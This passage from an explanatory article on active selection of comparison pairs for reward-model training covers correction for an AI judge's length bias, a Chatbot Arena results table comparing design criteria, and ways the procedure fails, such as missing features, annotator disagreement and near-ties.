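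Suppose the judge favours long answers, and length and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.9 among the chosen pairs. If we also have to estimate the length bias, only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the apparent information about helpfulness remains. The same formula removes the effect of unselected parameters in the robot study. Du and colleagues minimise tr(GI⁻¹), where I is the information that remains after accounting for the bias and G measures how strongly each direction of θ affects the trained model's behaviour.

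They tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They averaged their results over 17 judges, 15 combinations of budgets (32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels) and 15 random splits of the data. Regret measures how far the resulting behaviour is from the behaviour of a reference fitted to separate human votes.

| How the method chooses pairs | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Human choices predicted |
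|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Weighted by G, ignoring the bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Weighted by G, adjusted for the bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjustment cut regret by 29% compared with the same criterion without it, and by 19% compared with D-optimality. Accuracy on human choices hardly changed. The adjusted design depends on knowing what form the bias takes. In a simulation, it did worse than the unadjusted design when there was little past data for learning this, equally well when the past sample was about as large as the new one, and better when the past sample was twice as large.

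### How the procedure fails

**The features don't capture what annotators care about.** If annotators care about factual accuracy and the features don't reflect it, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong θ. In Du and colleagues' test, the reward had two features, and predictions of human choices stayed between 57% and 58.3% accurate although regret varied almost sevenfold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the reward models from joint selection picked the better answer 91% of the time on easy general questions, but only 56% to 63% of the time on coding questions. A sign of this problem is that accuracy on the random test pairs stops rising as labels accumulate. Better features or a more flexible reward model may help then, but a better design won't.

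**Annotators disagree.** Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers 90% of the time and the other half prefer long ones 90% of the time. The pooled labels are 50:50, so the model estimates a gap of zero and gives these pairs the largest weight, p(1 − p) = 0.25. Fitting the reliability number β doesn't help, because the model still assumes that everyone shares the same θ. The developer can tell disagreement from noise by asking the same people again after a delay. These annotators would repeat their choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% for people choosing at random. If the groups are real, the developer has to fit a separate θ for each or decide whose preferences should count.

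**Near-ties use up the labeling budget.** With a reward gap of 0.01, annotators pick the better answer 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 160,000 labels to distinguish that from a coin toss by two standard errors. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes selects these near-ties, which may explain why it did worse than random choice in the Chatbot Arena test. The D criterion avoids pairs of nearly identical answers, because their z is small, but it can still choose pairs that differ in many ways and are equally good. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is exactly tied, and their design algorithm would normally never finish if one were. A developer can prevent this by setting the smallest gap that matters and dropping a pair once the whole interval for its gap lies within that distance of zero.
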